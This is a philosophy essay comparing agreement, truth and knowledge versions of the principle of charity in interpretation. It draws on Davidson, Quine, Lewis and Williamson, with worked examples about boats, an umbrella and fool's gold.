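# Agreement, truth or knowledge: three versions of the principle of charity in interpretation

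## What an interpreter has to work out, and why charity comes in

The principle of charity is a rule in the philosophy of language and mind for deciding what people mean and believe. It favours interpretations on which people get things right. An interpretation assigns meanings to the words of a subject, the person or other creature being interpreted, and contents to the subject's beliefs and desires. If two interpretations fit everything a subject says and does, but one makes the subject wrong about nearly everything in plain view, the principle counts against that one.

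Philosophers have argued about the principle of charity since 1959, and much of the argument is about what "right" means. It might mean agreeing with the interpreter, believing what is true, or, as the British philosopher Timothy Williamson holds, knowing. These three readings give the same result in most everyday cases. They differ when the interpreter has evidence that the subject lacks, as when a doctor reads a patient's test results before the patient does. An AI system might have such evidence about nearly everyone it talks to. A prior question is why an interpreter should assume that the subject is right about anything at all.

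### One observation, two unknowns

The American philosopher Donald Davidson (1974), in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, uses an example about boats. Ketches and yawls both have two masts and differ in where the smaller, rear mast stands. You and a friend watch a ketch sail by, and your friend says, "Look at that handsome yawl." She may have misjudged the position of the mast, in which case she means by "yawl" what everyone else means and has a false belief about the boat. Or she may see the mast perfectly well and use "yawl" for the kind of boat that others call a ketch, in which case her belief is true but her use of the word is odd.

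Her words and the boat are the same either way. You could work out what she believes about the mast if you knew what she meant by "yawl", or the reverse, but you know neither. Her accepting the sentence is, in Davidson's phrase, "the vector of two forces", here her belief and her meaning, and you can't work out the size of each force from one observed result.

Davidson thought that if her eyesight is good and her view is clear, the second reading is more plausible. This judgment assumes, before anyone has settled what her word means, that a person with good eyes at that distance will mostly have true beliefs about where a mast is. That assumption is a small application of charity. Only one word is in doubt here because the friends share the rest of their language, but the philosophical problem arises when the interpreter and the speaker share no language to begin with.

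### Wilson's names, Quine's linguist, Davidson's interpreter

N. L. Wilson, who named the principle in 1959, was concerned with proper names. *Charity, Self Interpretation, and Belief* (Jackman 2003) quotes his rule that a name refers to whichever individual "will make the largest possible number" of the speaker's statements true. A speaker might say that Verdi composed *Aida*, composed *Otello*, was born in 1813 and died in Venice. The first three statements are true of Giuseppe Verdi, who died in Milan. Only the last two are true of Richard Wagner. By Wilson's rule, the name therefore refers to Verdi, and we have to settle that before we can tell that the speaker is wrong about where he died.

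Willard Van Orman Quine carried the idea over to translation in *Word and Object* (1960). He held that people learn language from cues that everyone present can observe, and that only people's dispositions to respond openly to such cues can justify comparing meanings. His thought experiment places a linguist among speakers of a completely unknown language. In the usual account, given in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson*, a rabbit runs past and a speaker says "Gavagai!" Using herself as a model of the speaker, the linguist reflects that in his place she would have been ready to say "Lo, a rabbit!", and she tentatively pairs the two sentences.

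Quine cited Wilson with approval and drew a maxim for translators: "one's interlocutor's silliness, beyond a certain point, is less likely than bad translation." If a translation manual has the speakers asserting startling falsehoods, the translator should suspect the manual. Ten years later, as Jackman recounts, Quine put forward a firmer rule, "Save the obvious", by which the translator must make obvious sentences come out true. He applied it first to logic. If speakers accept a compound sentence but will not accept one of its parts, that is a reason not to translate the connecting word as "and". He applied it equally to sentences about the weather. If speakers will not accept a sentence while standing in the rain, the sentence probably does not mean that it is raining.

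These rules differ from Wilson's, although textbooks often treat them as the same. Quine's later rule protects sentences that nearly everyone accepts without hesitation and offers little guidance about the rest. Wilson's rule covers everything the speaker says using the name. Under it, an interpreter could give up an obvious truth if that were the only way to keep enough less obvious ones.

Davidson kept Quine's scene but changed the task. His radical interpreter is imagined to start with no knowledge of the subject's language or beliefs. She may observe which sentences the subject holds true, and in what circumstances. This does not beg the question, because she can know that he holds a sentence true without knowing which truth he takes it to express. But there is still a threat of circularity, which Amoretti, De Caro and Ervas describe in *One Hundred Years of Donald Davidson*. She needs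 to know what the subject's sentences mean to find out what he believes, and the reverse is also true. They describe Davidson's way out as finding a method of "holding one factor steady", and the factor he chose was belief.

In the rabbit example, Davidson's interpreter begins with records of single occasions, such as that at noon on Saturday this speaker held "Gavagai!" true and a rabbit was visible to him. From enough of these she generalizes that speakers of the language hold "Gavagai!" true when, and only when, a rabbit is visible to them. She then concludes that "Gavagai!" *is* true, as spoken by a given speaker, if and only if a rabbit is visible to that speaker. Davidson needed charity for this last step, from what speakers hold true to what is true. The conclusion pairs a sentence with a state of the world, whereas Quine's linguist paired one sentence with another.

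The generalization doesn't establish the conclusion, because it concerns what people accept and the conclusion concerns what would make them right. The same records fit the hypothesis that "Gavagai!" means that a fox is near, and that these speakers mistake every rabbit for a fox and every fox for something else. Observing more rabbits will not refute this hypothesis. The interpreter can reach the conclusion only by assuming that people are mostly right about the animals in front of them.

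This is why Davidson called charity "a condition of having a workable theory" and denied that it is a kindness, or even a choice. You can't say that someone is mistaken until you have assigned a meaning to their sentence, and you can only work out meanings by treating most of what they accept as correct. He left room for errors that the interpreter can explain, such as those that come from a bad view or from being poorly taught about boats. He asked the interpreter to optimize agreement between herself and the speaker, and that choice has drawbacks.

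### A way of finding out, or a condition of being correct

So far charity looks like practical advice for an interpreter. A more ambitious version treats it as a constitutive principle, one that lays down what makes an interpretation correct rather than how to discover the correct one. Compare a tip for guessing which candidate won an election with the rule that the candidate with the most votes wins. The tip may be good and still sometimes fail. The rule can't pick the wrong winner, because it determines who the winner is.

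Lewis (1974), in *Radical Interpretation*, distinguished more sharply than earlier writers between how we could find out what someone thinks and means and what determines it. He asked readers to imagine getting to know a man called Karl from scratch. They have all the physical facts about Karl that they could use, including how he moves, what light and sound reach him, his whole physical history, and which of these things depend causally on which. From these facts they must work out what he believes and desires, expressed both in their language and in his, and what his sentences mean. No investigator will ever have all this information, but that didn't matter to Lewis because his question was "how do the facts determine these facts?", that is, how the physical facts determine the facts about Karl's beliefs, desires and meanings. The all-knowing interpreter dramatizes this question but isn't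 needed to ask it.

Lewis assumed what he called a minimal materialism. Two Karls who were exactly alike in every physical respect, and whose physical surroundings acted on them in the same ways, could not differ in what they believed or meant. If so, there must be principles that lead from the physical facts to the facts about belief and meaning, and Lewis proposed six. One was charity. Another required that Karl's beliefs and desires give him good reasons for his bodily movements. The other four concerned language. They required that Karl take part in a practice of speaking truly, that the rules assigning truth conditions to his sentences be finite and preferably simple, that his beliefs normally show in what he is disposed to say, and that his attitudes be the same whether one states them in his language or in ours.

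Lewis took these from common sense. Ordinary people have a general theory of persons, made up mostly of platitudes about how belief, desire, speech and perception are related. In his view, that theory implicitly defines belief and desire, so something counts as a person's system of beliefs, desires and meanings if and only if it more or less conforms to the theory. Charity is then part of the account of what it is to have a belief, much as being unmarried is part of the account of being a bachelor, though Lewis was careful not to rest his case on the notion of truth by definition.

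What counts against the principle of charity depends on whether it is taken as a rule of thumb for interpreters or as part of what determines meaning. Critics have often pointed out that people readily ascribe false and even inconsistent beliefs to one another, and the philosopher Alvin Goldman treated charity as a rival to psychological theories of how we read minds, such as the theory that we imagine ourselves in the other person's place. Jackman replies that such findings bear on charity only as a description of practice. On his reading, Wilson's rule was part of an explanation of how words refer to things, not a description of practice, whereas Quine's maxim about silliness was a useful rule of thumb for investigating facts about meaning that hold independently of it. Jackman's reading of Wilson is persuasive, and he accepts its consequence that even one clear case in which the principle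 assigns the wrong meaning is a counterexample, though a mere rule of thumb could allow such exceptions.

The constitutive reading also makes the problem of the better-informed interpreter as large as it can be, because Lewis's imagined interpreter knows every physical fact about Karl, including facts about his blood chemistry that Karl has never suspected. A rule that simply attributed her opinions to Karl would credit him with detailed beliefs about physiology that he does not have. Lewis saw this, and tied what Karl ought to believe to Karl's own history of evidence.

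### Why coherence is not enough

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy divides Davidson's charity into two parts. Coherence requires that the subject reason largely in accordance with logic. Correspondence requires that the subject respond to the surroundings as the interpreter would in the same position. Coherence seems much the safer requirement, since people are often wrong about the world, but a creature whose states show no consistency at all hardly seems to have beliefs. Perhaps an interpreter could rely on coherence alone, with no separate requirement about the subject's link to the world, and this might avoid the dispute about "right".

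Williamson, in chapter 8 of *The Philosophy of Philosophy* (2007), argued that coherence alone cannot determine the right interpretation. He starts with an interpretation, Int, that gives a subject a sensible, coherent set of attitudes. A second interpretation, Int\*, systematically replaces the contents that Int assigns with others, while preserving every logical relation among them. The mind that Int\* describes is just as coherent, but its thoughts are no longer connected to the subject's surroundings. If coherence were the only test, there would be no reason to prefer Int.

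An everyday example, not Williamson's own, illustrates the replacement. Mara sees rain through her window and picks up an umbrella. Far away in the Andes, on a mountain she has never heard of, there is a hut with a door.

| | On Int | On Int\* |
|---|---|---|
| Mara is 90 per cent confident that | rain is falling on her street | snow is falling on the mountain |
| She is sure that, if she takes the umbrella, | she will stay dry | the hut door will stay shut |
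| She is sure that, if she leaves it, | she will stay dry only if there is no rain | the door will stay shut only if there is no snow |
| She wants | to stay dry | the door to stay shut |
| She does this: | takes the umbrella | takes the umbrella |

The right-hand column is bizarre, but it contains no mistake in reasoning. Suppose that on Int she values staying dry at 10 and carrying the umbrella at −1, and that she is certain to stay dry if it doesn't rain. Taking the umbrella has an expected value of 10 − 1 = 9. Leaving it has an expected value of 0.1 × 10 = 1, since she thinks there is a one in ten chance that it isn't raining. On Int\* she values the shut door at 10 and carrying the umbrella at −1, and the expected values are again 9 and 1, so she is sensible to take the umbrella on both interpretations.

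This does not depend on the choice of numbers. We can describe Mara's world by five yes-or-no facts: whether it is raining on the street, whether Mara is dry, whether there is snow on the mountain, whether the door is shut, and whether the umbrella has been taken. That gives 32 possible situations, and we can treat the content of a belief as the set of situations in which the belief would be true. The operation π swaps each situation's answer about rain with its answer about snow, and its answer about Mara with its answer about the door, but leaves the answer about the umbrella unchanged. Wherever Int assigns a content p, Int\* assigns π(p), the set of situations that results from applying π to every member of p.

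Because π pairs situations one to one, p entails q exactly when π(p) entails π(q), and contents that were consistent together remain so. If Int\* assigns π(p) the same degree of confidence that Int assigned p, and assigns each swapped situation the value its original had, then every expected value stays the same. And because π doesn't change the umbrella facts, the best act on Int\* is still the movement that Mara's body makes. So Int\* also passes Lewis's test that attitudes should give good reasons for behaviour, which is a stronger test than logical consistency.

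A defender of coherence will want to appeal to what Mara sees, on the grounds that someone looking at rain ought to believe that it is raining. Whether Int\* violates this demand depends on how we describe the looking. If it means that it *seems to her* that rain is falling, Int\* meets the demand, because it replaces the content of the seeming as well as the belief. It seems to her that snow is falling on the mountain, and she believes accordingly. If the looking means that there is rain outside her window and light from it is reaching her eyes, Int\* does violate the demand, but the demand is then no longer one of coherence, because it connects her beliefs to what is happening in her street.

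Some philosophers would reject the first step because they hold that the felt character of an experience itself fixes a kind of content, which no interpreter can reassign. This would rule out Int\* for some of Mara's states. It helps less with her beliefs about this particular street, since a street that looked the same in another city would give her an experience with the same felt character. Defenders of the view often appeal to causal connections to settle which objects a thought is about. Another reply is that Int is simpler, which may well be true for an interpreter with our vocabulary, but it would be strange if Mara's belief were about rain only because that makes the description of her shorter.

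A third response is to accept the result as harmless. Davidson allowed that several interpretations might serve equally well, and compared choosing among them to choosing between Fahrenheit and Celsius. The comparison suits interpretations that already meet both halves of his charity, but not Int and Int\*, which differ on whether Mara has any belief about the weather on her street. Lewis had a better attitude to such pairs. He wrote that if anyone ever proved that the known constraints allowed two perfect solutions that differed in what a person believed, that would show that "we have not yet found all the constraints". Coherence allows two such solutions, so the constraints must include a link to the world, and the question is what kind of link.

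Agreement maximization favours Int because of what the interpreter believes. Someone standing beside Mara believes that rain is falling and has no opinion about the hut, so she shares the beliefs that Int gives Mara but not those that Int\* gives her. Truth maximization ignores the interpreter's opinions and favours the interpretation that makes more of Mara's beliefs true. On most days this is also Int. But suppose that snow is falling on the mountain, the door is shut, and Mara, under her umbrella, is dry. Then π swaps one yes for another and leaves the actual situation unchanged, so each of Mara's beliefs has the same truth value on Int\* as on Int. The two interpretations tie on truth that afternoon, and a truth maximizer would have to consider other days to break the tie. They would also tie on agreement for an interpreter with a camera on the hut, because she would share the beliefs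 about the snow and the door as readily as those about the rain.

Knowledge maximization favours interpretations on which the subject's judgements are knowledge, so it can decide this case without evidence from another afternoon. Mara can see the rain, but she has no way of telling what is happening on the mountain, so on Int\* her belief about the snow is true by luck and is not knowledge.

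## Charity as agreement with the interpreter

Agreement maximization favoured the sensible account of Mara because an interpreter standing beside her already believed that it was raining. Whenever two interpretations fit a subject's behaviour equally well, the interpreter prefers the one on which the subject shares more of her beliefs. Ascribed beliefs about things on which the interpreter has no opinion do not add to the agreement. It makes no difference whether the shared beliefs are true, or whether the subject had any way of forming them.

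### Davidson's statements of the rule

Davidson stated the rule in several ways between 1973 and 1977 that are not quite equivalent. In "Radical Interpretation" (1973), he asked the interpreter to count speakers as correct "when plausibly possible, according, of course, to our own view of what is right". Bennett (1985), in *Critical notice of Davidson's Inquiries into Truth and Interpretation*, quotes another passage from the same paper, where Davidson wanted a theory that "maximizes agreement", which he explained as making the subject right, "as far as we can tell, as often as possible".

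According to the 1973 paper, if we cannot interpret a creature's behaviour as revealing beliefs that are "largely consistent and true by our own standards", we have no reason to treat it as rational, as a believer or as a speaker. *Davidson*, an exposition of the paper on the Philosophy Forum website, takes this as a claim about our grounds for judging. On this reading, dolphins might have beliefs so unlike ours that we could not translate them, and we would then have no grounds for calling them rational or for denying that they are.

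The later papers also emphasize agreement. In *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, the interpreter begins by matching each sentence with conditions that obtain, "in our own opinion", just when the speaker holds the sentence true. In *The Method of Truth in Metaphysics*, first published in 1977, Davidson (2001) argued that we can attribute error only against a widely shared background, so error is always local rather than massive.

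"Our own view of what is right" could mean two things. The goal of interpretation might be agreement with the interpreter, or it might be to interpret the subject as being right, with the interpreter's opinions as her only means of judging what is right. On the second reading, the interpreter is like a teacher who has only an answer key to mark an exam from. A pupil whose answer matches a misprint in the key is still wrong. Davidson's phrase "as far as we can tell" suggests that he thought of the interpreter's opinions in this second way, but his main argument is about agreement itself.

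### The argument from the holism of belief

Davidson thought that agreement was more than a convenient place to start, because nobody could interpret anyone without it. His argument runs as follows.

1. A belief has its content through its place among other beliefs. (This is the holism of belief.)
2. So whoever ascribes one belief to a subject also ascribes many others around it.
3. The interpreter can draw these other beliefs only from her own.
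4. So she must find that the subject agrees with her on most matters, even when she ascribes a belief that she thinks is false.

Davidson's example in the 1977 essay is the belief that a cloud is passing before the sun. If I ascribe this belief to you, I have to suppose that you have many other beliefs about clouds and the sun, and that they resemble mine closely enough for me to call your belief one about a cloud. I may think you are mistaken about this cloud. But if I also decide that you think clouds are underground, have no visible parts and let all light through, I should ask whether your word means "cloud" at all. Davidson said that we identify beliefs only "within a dense pattern of beliefs" (quoted in Ward 1989, *Skepticism and Davidson's Omniscient Interpreter Argument*).

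Holism is plausible for a belief like this one, but it doesn't determine which surrounding beliefs you need, or how many. Davidson could not limit them to those true by definition, because he followed Quine in denying a sharp line between truths of meaning and truths of fact. In "Thought and Talk" (1975), he argued that there must be "endless true beliefs" about an object before it can become the subject matter of a belief. Bennett could make sense of this only by assuming that to think about a particular thing is to think of it as whatever fits some long description, and he rejected that assumption.

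An example supports him. Some people might believe that the sun is a small fire a few miles up, that it dies every evening and that a new one is born at dawn. They would be wrong about its size, distance, history and composition, but their beliefs would still be about the sun, because that is what they point at and shade their eyes from. A defender of Davidson can reply that they would also have many true beliefs about it, for example that it is bright and warm and comes up in the east. They would, but these are all things they can see or feel. The example suggests that a modest number of observations is enough for a belief to be about the sun, and that these observations matter because of how people come by them.

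The move from ascribing the surrounding beliefs to sharing them is weaker. Suppose you wake in an unfamiliar room, see the light behind a blind grow dim and conclude that a cloud is passing before the sun. I know that it is midnight and that the blind covers a lamp on a wall. To make sense of your belief about the cloud, I have to suppose that you also believe it is daytime, that there is a window behind the blind and that the sun was shining through it a moment ago. I reject all of these beliefs, but they still support the ascription, because what matters is how they are related to one another and to the belief about the cloud. Ward quotes the philosopher Colin McGinn, who made the general point in 1977 that holism about belief does not require any of the related beliefs to be true. For the same reason, it does not require the interpreter to share them.

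We still agree that clouds block light and that the sun shines by day, and I could not have told the story without some shared general beliefs like these. Davidson's defender can add that an interpreter who started from scratch would have learned your word for clouds by seeing what you applied it to, so you and the interpreter must once have agreed about particular clouds too. Both points seem right to me, but they only establish agreement on some general truths and on a sample of easily observed cases, which is much less than agreement on most matters.

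The claim that an interpreter can draw only on her own beliefs is ambiguous. She can't ascribe a thought that she is unable to think, but she can think many things that she doesn't believe. A historian of astrology may find in a Renaissance physician's books the belief that Saturn makes people melancholy, along with dozens of supporting beliefs about houses and conjunctions, and ascribe them all to the physician while accepting almost none of them.

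Davidson answers that a radical interpreter has no books she can read. He wrote in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* that when she knows nothing of the language, "the only possibility at the start is to assume general agreement on beliefs." This is his strongest argument, and Bennett accepts part of it. An interpreter ought to ascribe an error only if she can explain it, and she can't explain errors until she has some account of the subject's mind, so she does well not to ascribe any at first. But Bennett calls this "merely the simplest of many possible ways" to begin.

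He does not describe the other ways, but one would be to assume from the start that people are subject to the usual illusions. For example, the moon looks larger near the horizon. Suppose speakers of an unknown language accept a certain sentence about the moon only when it is low in the sky. An interpreter who allows no error at the start will take the sentence to mean that the moon is low, since she believes that its size does not change. An interpreter who allows for illusions will also consider "The moon is large tonight." She has made some progress without assuming that the speakers agree with her about the moon.

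Bennett also asks what is unintelligible about a creature whose "perceptual bad luck and intellectual frailty" leave it wrong about most simple matters. Ward replies on Davidson's behalf that nobody could interpret such a creature, so nobody would have reason to think that it used a language. This reply depends on the assumption that interpretation requires agreement, which Bennett denies. Ward objects that Bennett assumes such a creature is possible. Neither gives an independent argument for the assumption. Bennett does concede that we may lose our grip on what people think if we find too much *unreason* in them, but he thinks this might be right only because it concerns reason rather than truth. But reason alone can't select the right interpretation, as the case of Mara and the hut showed. Interpretation therefore still needs some link between belief and the world, but the argument from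 holism doesn't show that this link is agreement on most matters.

### Optimizing instead of maximizing

Davidson said in 1973 that the interpreter should maximize agreement, and in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* that she should optimize it. An invented case like Quine's shows the difference. An interpreter has watched a speaker on 25 occasions. He accepted the sentence "Vel!" on 18 occasions when she could see a rabbit, refused it on five when a hare sat close by in daylight, and accepted it on two when a hare ran past at dusk. She considers four meanings for the sentence.

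| If "Vel!" means that there is a | she agrees with him on | and disagrees about |
|---|---|---|
| hare | 2 occasions | every rabbit, and the hares in daylight |
| rabbit or hare | 20 occasions | the five hares in daylight |
| rabbit | 23 occasions | the two hares at dusk |
| rabbit, or a hare at dusk | 25 occasions | nothing |

An interpreter who strictly maximized agreement would have to choose the last meaning, which is absurd. Anyone can reach perfect agreement by adding enough exceptions to the meaning of a word. Davidson's policy avoids this because he made agreement subject to "considerations of simplicity" and to what the interpreter knows about explicable error. "Rabbit" is the simpler meaning, and the two errors it attributes to the speaker are easy to explain, since people often mistake hares for rabbits in poor light.

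Now change one detail, so that the two hares he accepted as "Vel!" were sitting in front of him at noon. The score for "rabbit" is still 23 out of 25, but the interpreter can no longer explain the errors and ought to look for another meaning. The philosopher Bruce Vermazen, whom Ward quotes, reads Davidson in this spirit. What optimizing measures, on his reading, is which sorts of belief the two people share, and beliefs near the centre of a person's outlook seem to contribute most. (Counting beliefs raises difficulties of its own, since a person may have infinitely many.)

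The allowance for explicable error brings in a standard other than agreement. The interpreter disagrees with the speaker about two hares in both versions of the story, so she can't use the amount of agreement to decide which errors to tolerate. She has to consider whether a person with ordinary eyesight, standing where he stood, could have seen that the animal was a hare. A defender of agreement maximization might reply that the interpreter is still judging by her own beliefs, since these include her theory of eyesight. She is, but she would have to rely on her own beliefs to apply any standard, and the one she applies here concerns the speaker's position and abilities.

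For a similar reason, the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls Davidson's talk of maximizing agreement misleading. On its account, the interpreter ascribes beliefs she considers false whenever what she knows of the speaker's history and psychology makes this more reasonable. She has more latitude to do so when the sentence he puts forward as true is further removed from a feature of his situation. A speaker standing in the rain can hardly fail to notice it, but there are many reasonable ways to be wrong about why last year's harvest failed. This is a sensible way to interpret people, but it makes agreement look like a common by-product of interpretation rather than its aim. Davidson moved in the same direction in the introduction to his 1984 collection, where he wrote that understanding requires "the right sort of agreement". If only some agreement is of the right sort, then understanding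 depends at least partly on what distinguishes it from other agreement.

These qualifications are also lopsided, because Davidson asked the interpreter to explain the speaker's errors but not the points on which the two of them agree. Suppose an interpretation has the speaker agreeing with her about something he had no means of finding out. This unexplained agreement counts in the interpretation's favour, whereas an unexplained error would count against it. Perhaps the phrase "when plausibly possible" was meant to prevent this, since it is not plausible that he would be right about such a thing. But then plausibility depends once again on what the speaker was in a position to find out. The asymmetry matters most when the interpreter has evidence that the speaker lacks.

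### Errors that both people share

Bennett points out that an interpreter with mostly false beliefs could understand a subject who shared them, on the basis of complete agreement. Two sixteenth-century physicians might agree about the four humours, the causes of fever and the benefits of bleeding. They would understand each other very well, and maximizing agreement would give the right interpretation of each. Agreement maximization can therefore work as a method of interpretation despite a good deal of shared error, but the objection is damaging if agreement is supposed to show that people are mostly right.

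Davidson replied in "Thought and Talk" that false beliefs "tend to undermine the identification of the subject matter". If people are wrong enough about fever, it becomes doubtful that their beliefs are about fever at all. Ward finds this reply inconsistent with the rest of Davidson's view. We have to know what a belief is about before we can call it true or false, and according to Davidson, its place in a pattern of beliefs determines what it is about. A pattern of false beliefs could determine this as well as a pattern of true ones.

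Ward also considers the history of science, which suggests that beliefs shared by a whole age may turn out to be largely false. Davidson would answer that we can recognize an abandoned theory as a theory only because we can express so much of it in our own language. Ward grants that this shows how much we share with earlier scientists, but not that the shared beliefs are true. To show that they are, Ward relies on Davidson's argument about an imagined interpreter who knows everything, which belongs to the version of charity about truth.

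A worse case arises when only the interpreter is wrong. A traveller in a mining district believes that all the yellow nuggets there are gold. Some are pyrite, or fool's gold. The miners can tell the two apart and call the pyrite "pel". The traveller sees a miner pick up a piece of pyrite and say, "That is pel." Given what she believes, his statement is true if "pel" means gold and false if it means pyrite. To maximize agreement, she must choose gold, and so she attributes her own mistake to the miner, who has not made it.

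More observation may help her. If the miners throw pel into the river, she will need to explain why anyone would throw away gold, and she may begin to doubt her own opinion of the nuggets. But she may instead conclude that the miners think gold of this kind is unlucky, which would also fit their behaviour and would preserve the agreement about which nuggets are gold.

### Two interpreters, one subject

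A geologist now visits the same miners and sees the same things. She believes the nugget is pyrite, so to maximize agreement she must interpret "pel" as meaning pyrite. She and the traveller have applied the same rule to the same evidence about the miners but reached incompatible conclusions about what one man believes.

The traveller's error is no surprise if charity is a method of discovery. Any method gives bad results when people apply it with false assumptions, and the geologist can correct the traveller. The difficulty is much more serious if agreement is a constitutive principle, because what the miner believes would then depend on who was interpreting him, although nothing about him changes when the traveller leaves and the geologist arrives. The miner sorts nuggets correctly every day, whether or not anyone is interpreting him, and part of the explanation is that he believes this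 nugget is pyrite. It is therefore not enough to say that he believes it is gold relative to the traveller and pyrite relative to the geologist.

Davidson's comparison of equally good interpretations to the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales doesn't provide a defence here, because the traveller and the geologist disagree about the nugget itself. Someone who knows both scales can convert one reading into the other and find that both give the same temperature, but no conversion will reconcile what the traveller and the geologist believe.

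A better defence uses Davidson's own conclusion. If his argument is sound, the traveller and the geologist must agree about most things, because they can interpret each other, so their verdicts on the miner can differ only occasionally. But as we saw, the argument establishes much less agreement than Davidson claimed, and even a small difference in their verdicts means that they attribute different beliefs to the miner. Ward thinks that without the all-knowing interpreter, Davidson shows at most that someone with mostly false beliefs could not interpret someone with mostly true ones, or the reverse. If so, whether a creature counted as having beliefs at all could depend on who studied it.

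Most people would say that the geologist's verdict is correct, and the reason to prefer it is that the nugget is pyrite. Agreement maximization gives no reason to prefer it, since each visitor's interpretation of the miner has him agreeing with her.

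## Charity as true belief

The geologist's interpretation of the miner was preferable because of a fact about the nugget, and truth maximization makes facts of this kind the standard. Other things equal, the correct interpretation is the one that gives the subject the highest share of true beliefs, whoever is interpreting. The nugget is pyrite, so "pel" means pyrite when the miner says it, whether the traveller, the geologist or neither of them is listening.

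Suppose that an interpretation ascribes *n* beliefs to the subject, of which *t* are true and *a* are shared by the interpreter. Truth maximization scores the interpretation by *t*/*n*, and agreement maximization scores it by *a*/*n*. The value of *t* depends only on the interpretation and the world, but *a* depends on who the interpreter is.

Philosophers have also wanted such a principle for reasons beyond interpretation. Williamson (2004), in *Philosophical 'Intuitions' and Scepticism about Judgement*, looked for a reason to think that beliefs tend to be true. He argued that evolutionary explanations assume what they should explain, presumably because evolution favours useful behaviour, and we can connect useful behaviour with true belief only if we already have some account of what the creature's beliefs are about. If truth helps to determine what beliefs are about, that would give a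 reason to think they tend to be true. Williamson thought this kind of explanation more promising, but rejected truth maximization itself.

The words "other things equal" matter a good deal. We saw that an interpreter can reach perfect agreement by adding exceptions to the meaning of a word, and perfect truth is just as easy to reach. Suppose that no rain is falling on Mara's street today, but a neighbour's hose is spraying her window, and she has picked up her umbrella because of it. On the sensible interpretation, she falsely believes that it is raining. But an interpreter can swap the actual situation with another, *w*, in which all her beliefs are true and she also takes the umbrella, and leave the other 30 situations alone. After the swap, all her beliefs are true in the actual situation. The swap preserves entailments and expected values, as the earlier one did.

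The trick works for anyone who has consistent beliefs and is right about their own movements. A truth maximizer who cared about nothing else would find all such people infallible. But the trick replaces Mara's belief about rain with a convoluted one, that either rain is falling and things are not exactly as in *w*, or things are exactly as they actually are. The truth maximizer has to reject this interpretation because it is convoluted, and so must prefer simple contents as well as true beliefs.

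### From agreement to truth

Davidson argued from agreement to truth. In "A Coherence Theory of Truth and Knowledge" (1986), he imagined an interpreter who is omniscient about the world and about what would cause a speaker to accept any sentence. She uses the same method as everyone else, so she finds that the speaker mostly agrees with her, and since all her opinions are true, most of the speaker's must be true too. The main doubt about this argument is that it works equally well in reverse. If an interpreter whose beliefs are all false can interpret any speaker, and interpretation requires agreement, then most of what anyone believes is false. Thorpe (2017), in *Radical interpretation, scepticism, and the possibility of shared error*, grants that we could prefer the omniscient interpreter only if we already had a reason to think massive error impossible, which is what the argument was supposed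 to establish. Davidson himself came to think that the omniscient interpreter did not advance his case, and Sosa (2003), in *Davidson's Epistemology*, quotes him as regretting "these sorties into science fiction".

Williamson gives a shorter argument in *The Philosophy of Philosophy*. If charity is part of what makes an interpretation correct, then the interpreter is only a vivid way of posing the question, like the investigator Lewis imagined studying Karl. People have beliefs whether or not anyone interprets them. Without the interpreter, there are no opinions for the subject to agree with, and only the requirement that the subject's beliefs be true remains. In this sense, truth is prior to agreement. The omniscient interpreter illustrates this point, contrary to Davidson's use of her. She shares a belief with the subject exactly when it is true, so *a* and *t* are always equal for her,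 and we could have asked about *t* without mentioning her.

Thorpe argues that Davidson held the truth version all along, and bases this on what Davidson thought an interpretation was for. On this reading, an interpretation has to explain the speaker's behaviour in her actual surroundings as rational action. Suppose a Portuguese speaker says "Lá se vai um gato" ("There goes a cat") when cats go by. The interpreter has to explain why cats typically cause her to say this, not just why she makes the sound. An interpreter who thinks the animals are dogs is wrong about what needs explaining. Similarly, someone with false beliefs about what happened yesterday can't explain yesterday's events, however well they explain the events they believe happened.

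This is a good reason to prefer truth to agreement. Thorpe adds that the truth version, unlike agreement maximization in the miner's case, need not lead to incompatible verdicts on one speaker. But the argument from explanation supports truth maximization only for sentences that people accept or reject according to what is in front of them. The speaker's theory of why cats purr has no such link to a present cause, and the argument does not require us to interpret that theory as true if we can.

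### When the interpreter is wrong

The two versions give different results when the interpreter has false beliefs, as with the traveller who took pyrite for gold. Thorpe describes a more extreme case, in which the interpreter and the speaker are both brains in vats, wired together so that they have the same hallucination. Each takes the other to believe that it is sunny and that she has hands, and each believes these things too. This interpretation succeeds completely by the standard of agreement but is very poor by the standard of truth, although neither brain will ever find a reason to reject it.

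An interpreter cannot use this difference to choose between interpretations. To believe something is to take it to be true, so when she counts the subject's beliefs that she shares, and then counts those that are true as far as she can tell, she counts the same ones. Some of the beliefs on which she has no opinion may also be true, but she can't tell which. If we told the traveller to maximize truth instead of agreement, she would still decide that "pel" means gold.

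Thorpe uses this point to explain why Davidson so often wrote of what is right "by our own lights". Like the teacher with only an answer key, interpreters must rely on their own beliefs and may still fail.

The interpreter's aim affects what she should do next. If she is after truth, she has a reason to test the nugget with acid before she decides what the miner means, but if she is after agreement, the test is irrelevant because she and the miner already agree. When the geologist corrects her, she finds out on the truth version that she had misinterpreted the miner, whereas on the agreement version her old interpretation was correct while she held her old opinion, and a new one is correct now.

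Sosa reports that the philosopher Barry Stroud found a similar ambiguity in Davidson's claim that beliefs are generally true. The claim might mean that nobody's beliefs could be massively false, or only that nobody could correctly interpret a speaker as having mostly beliefs that the interpreter considers false. Agreement maximization supports only the second, weaker reading, while truth maximization supports the first, stronger one, at least when some reasonably simple interpretation makes most of the subject's beliefs true.

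Stroud thought that the weaker claim was enough to block the sceptic, who asks how we know that we are not wrong about almost everything. He compared the sceptic's suggestion to the sentence "I believe that it is raining, and it is not raining", which nobody can consistently believe. Sosa replies that it might have been dry while I believed that it was raining. Even if it made no sense to suppose this of any belief I actually hold, I might have held other beliefs that were false. He compares this to someone listing the numbers 2, 5, 7, 3 and 8. None of these numbers could have been greater than 10, but the person might have listed numbers that were. Sosa's reply seems right to me, and it means that an interpreter who cannot find massive error, judging by her own beliefs, has no assurance that there is none.

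### A brain that has only just entered the vat

If truth maximization rules out massive error, a single possible case of massive error would refute it. The traditional candidate is a brain that a computer stimulates to give it the experiences of ordinary life. We naturally suppose that such a brain has beliefs like ours and that nearly all of them are false.

There is a respectable reply in the case of a brain that has always been in a vat. Hilary Putnam argued in 1981 that nobody can refer to trees without causal contact with trees, or with things in terms of which they can describe trees. A lifelong brain in a vat has had no such contact. When it thinks "There is a tree", it may be thinking about whatever part of the computer program makes it seem to see a tree, and its thought may well be true. Thorpe accepts a similar result on Davidson's behalf, that you might be a brain in a vat but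 not one with mostly false beliefs.

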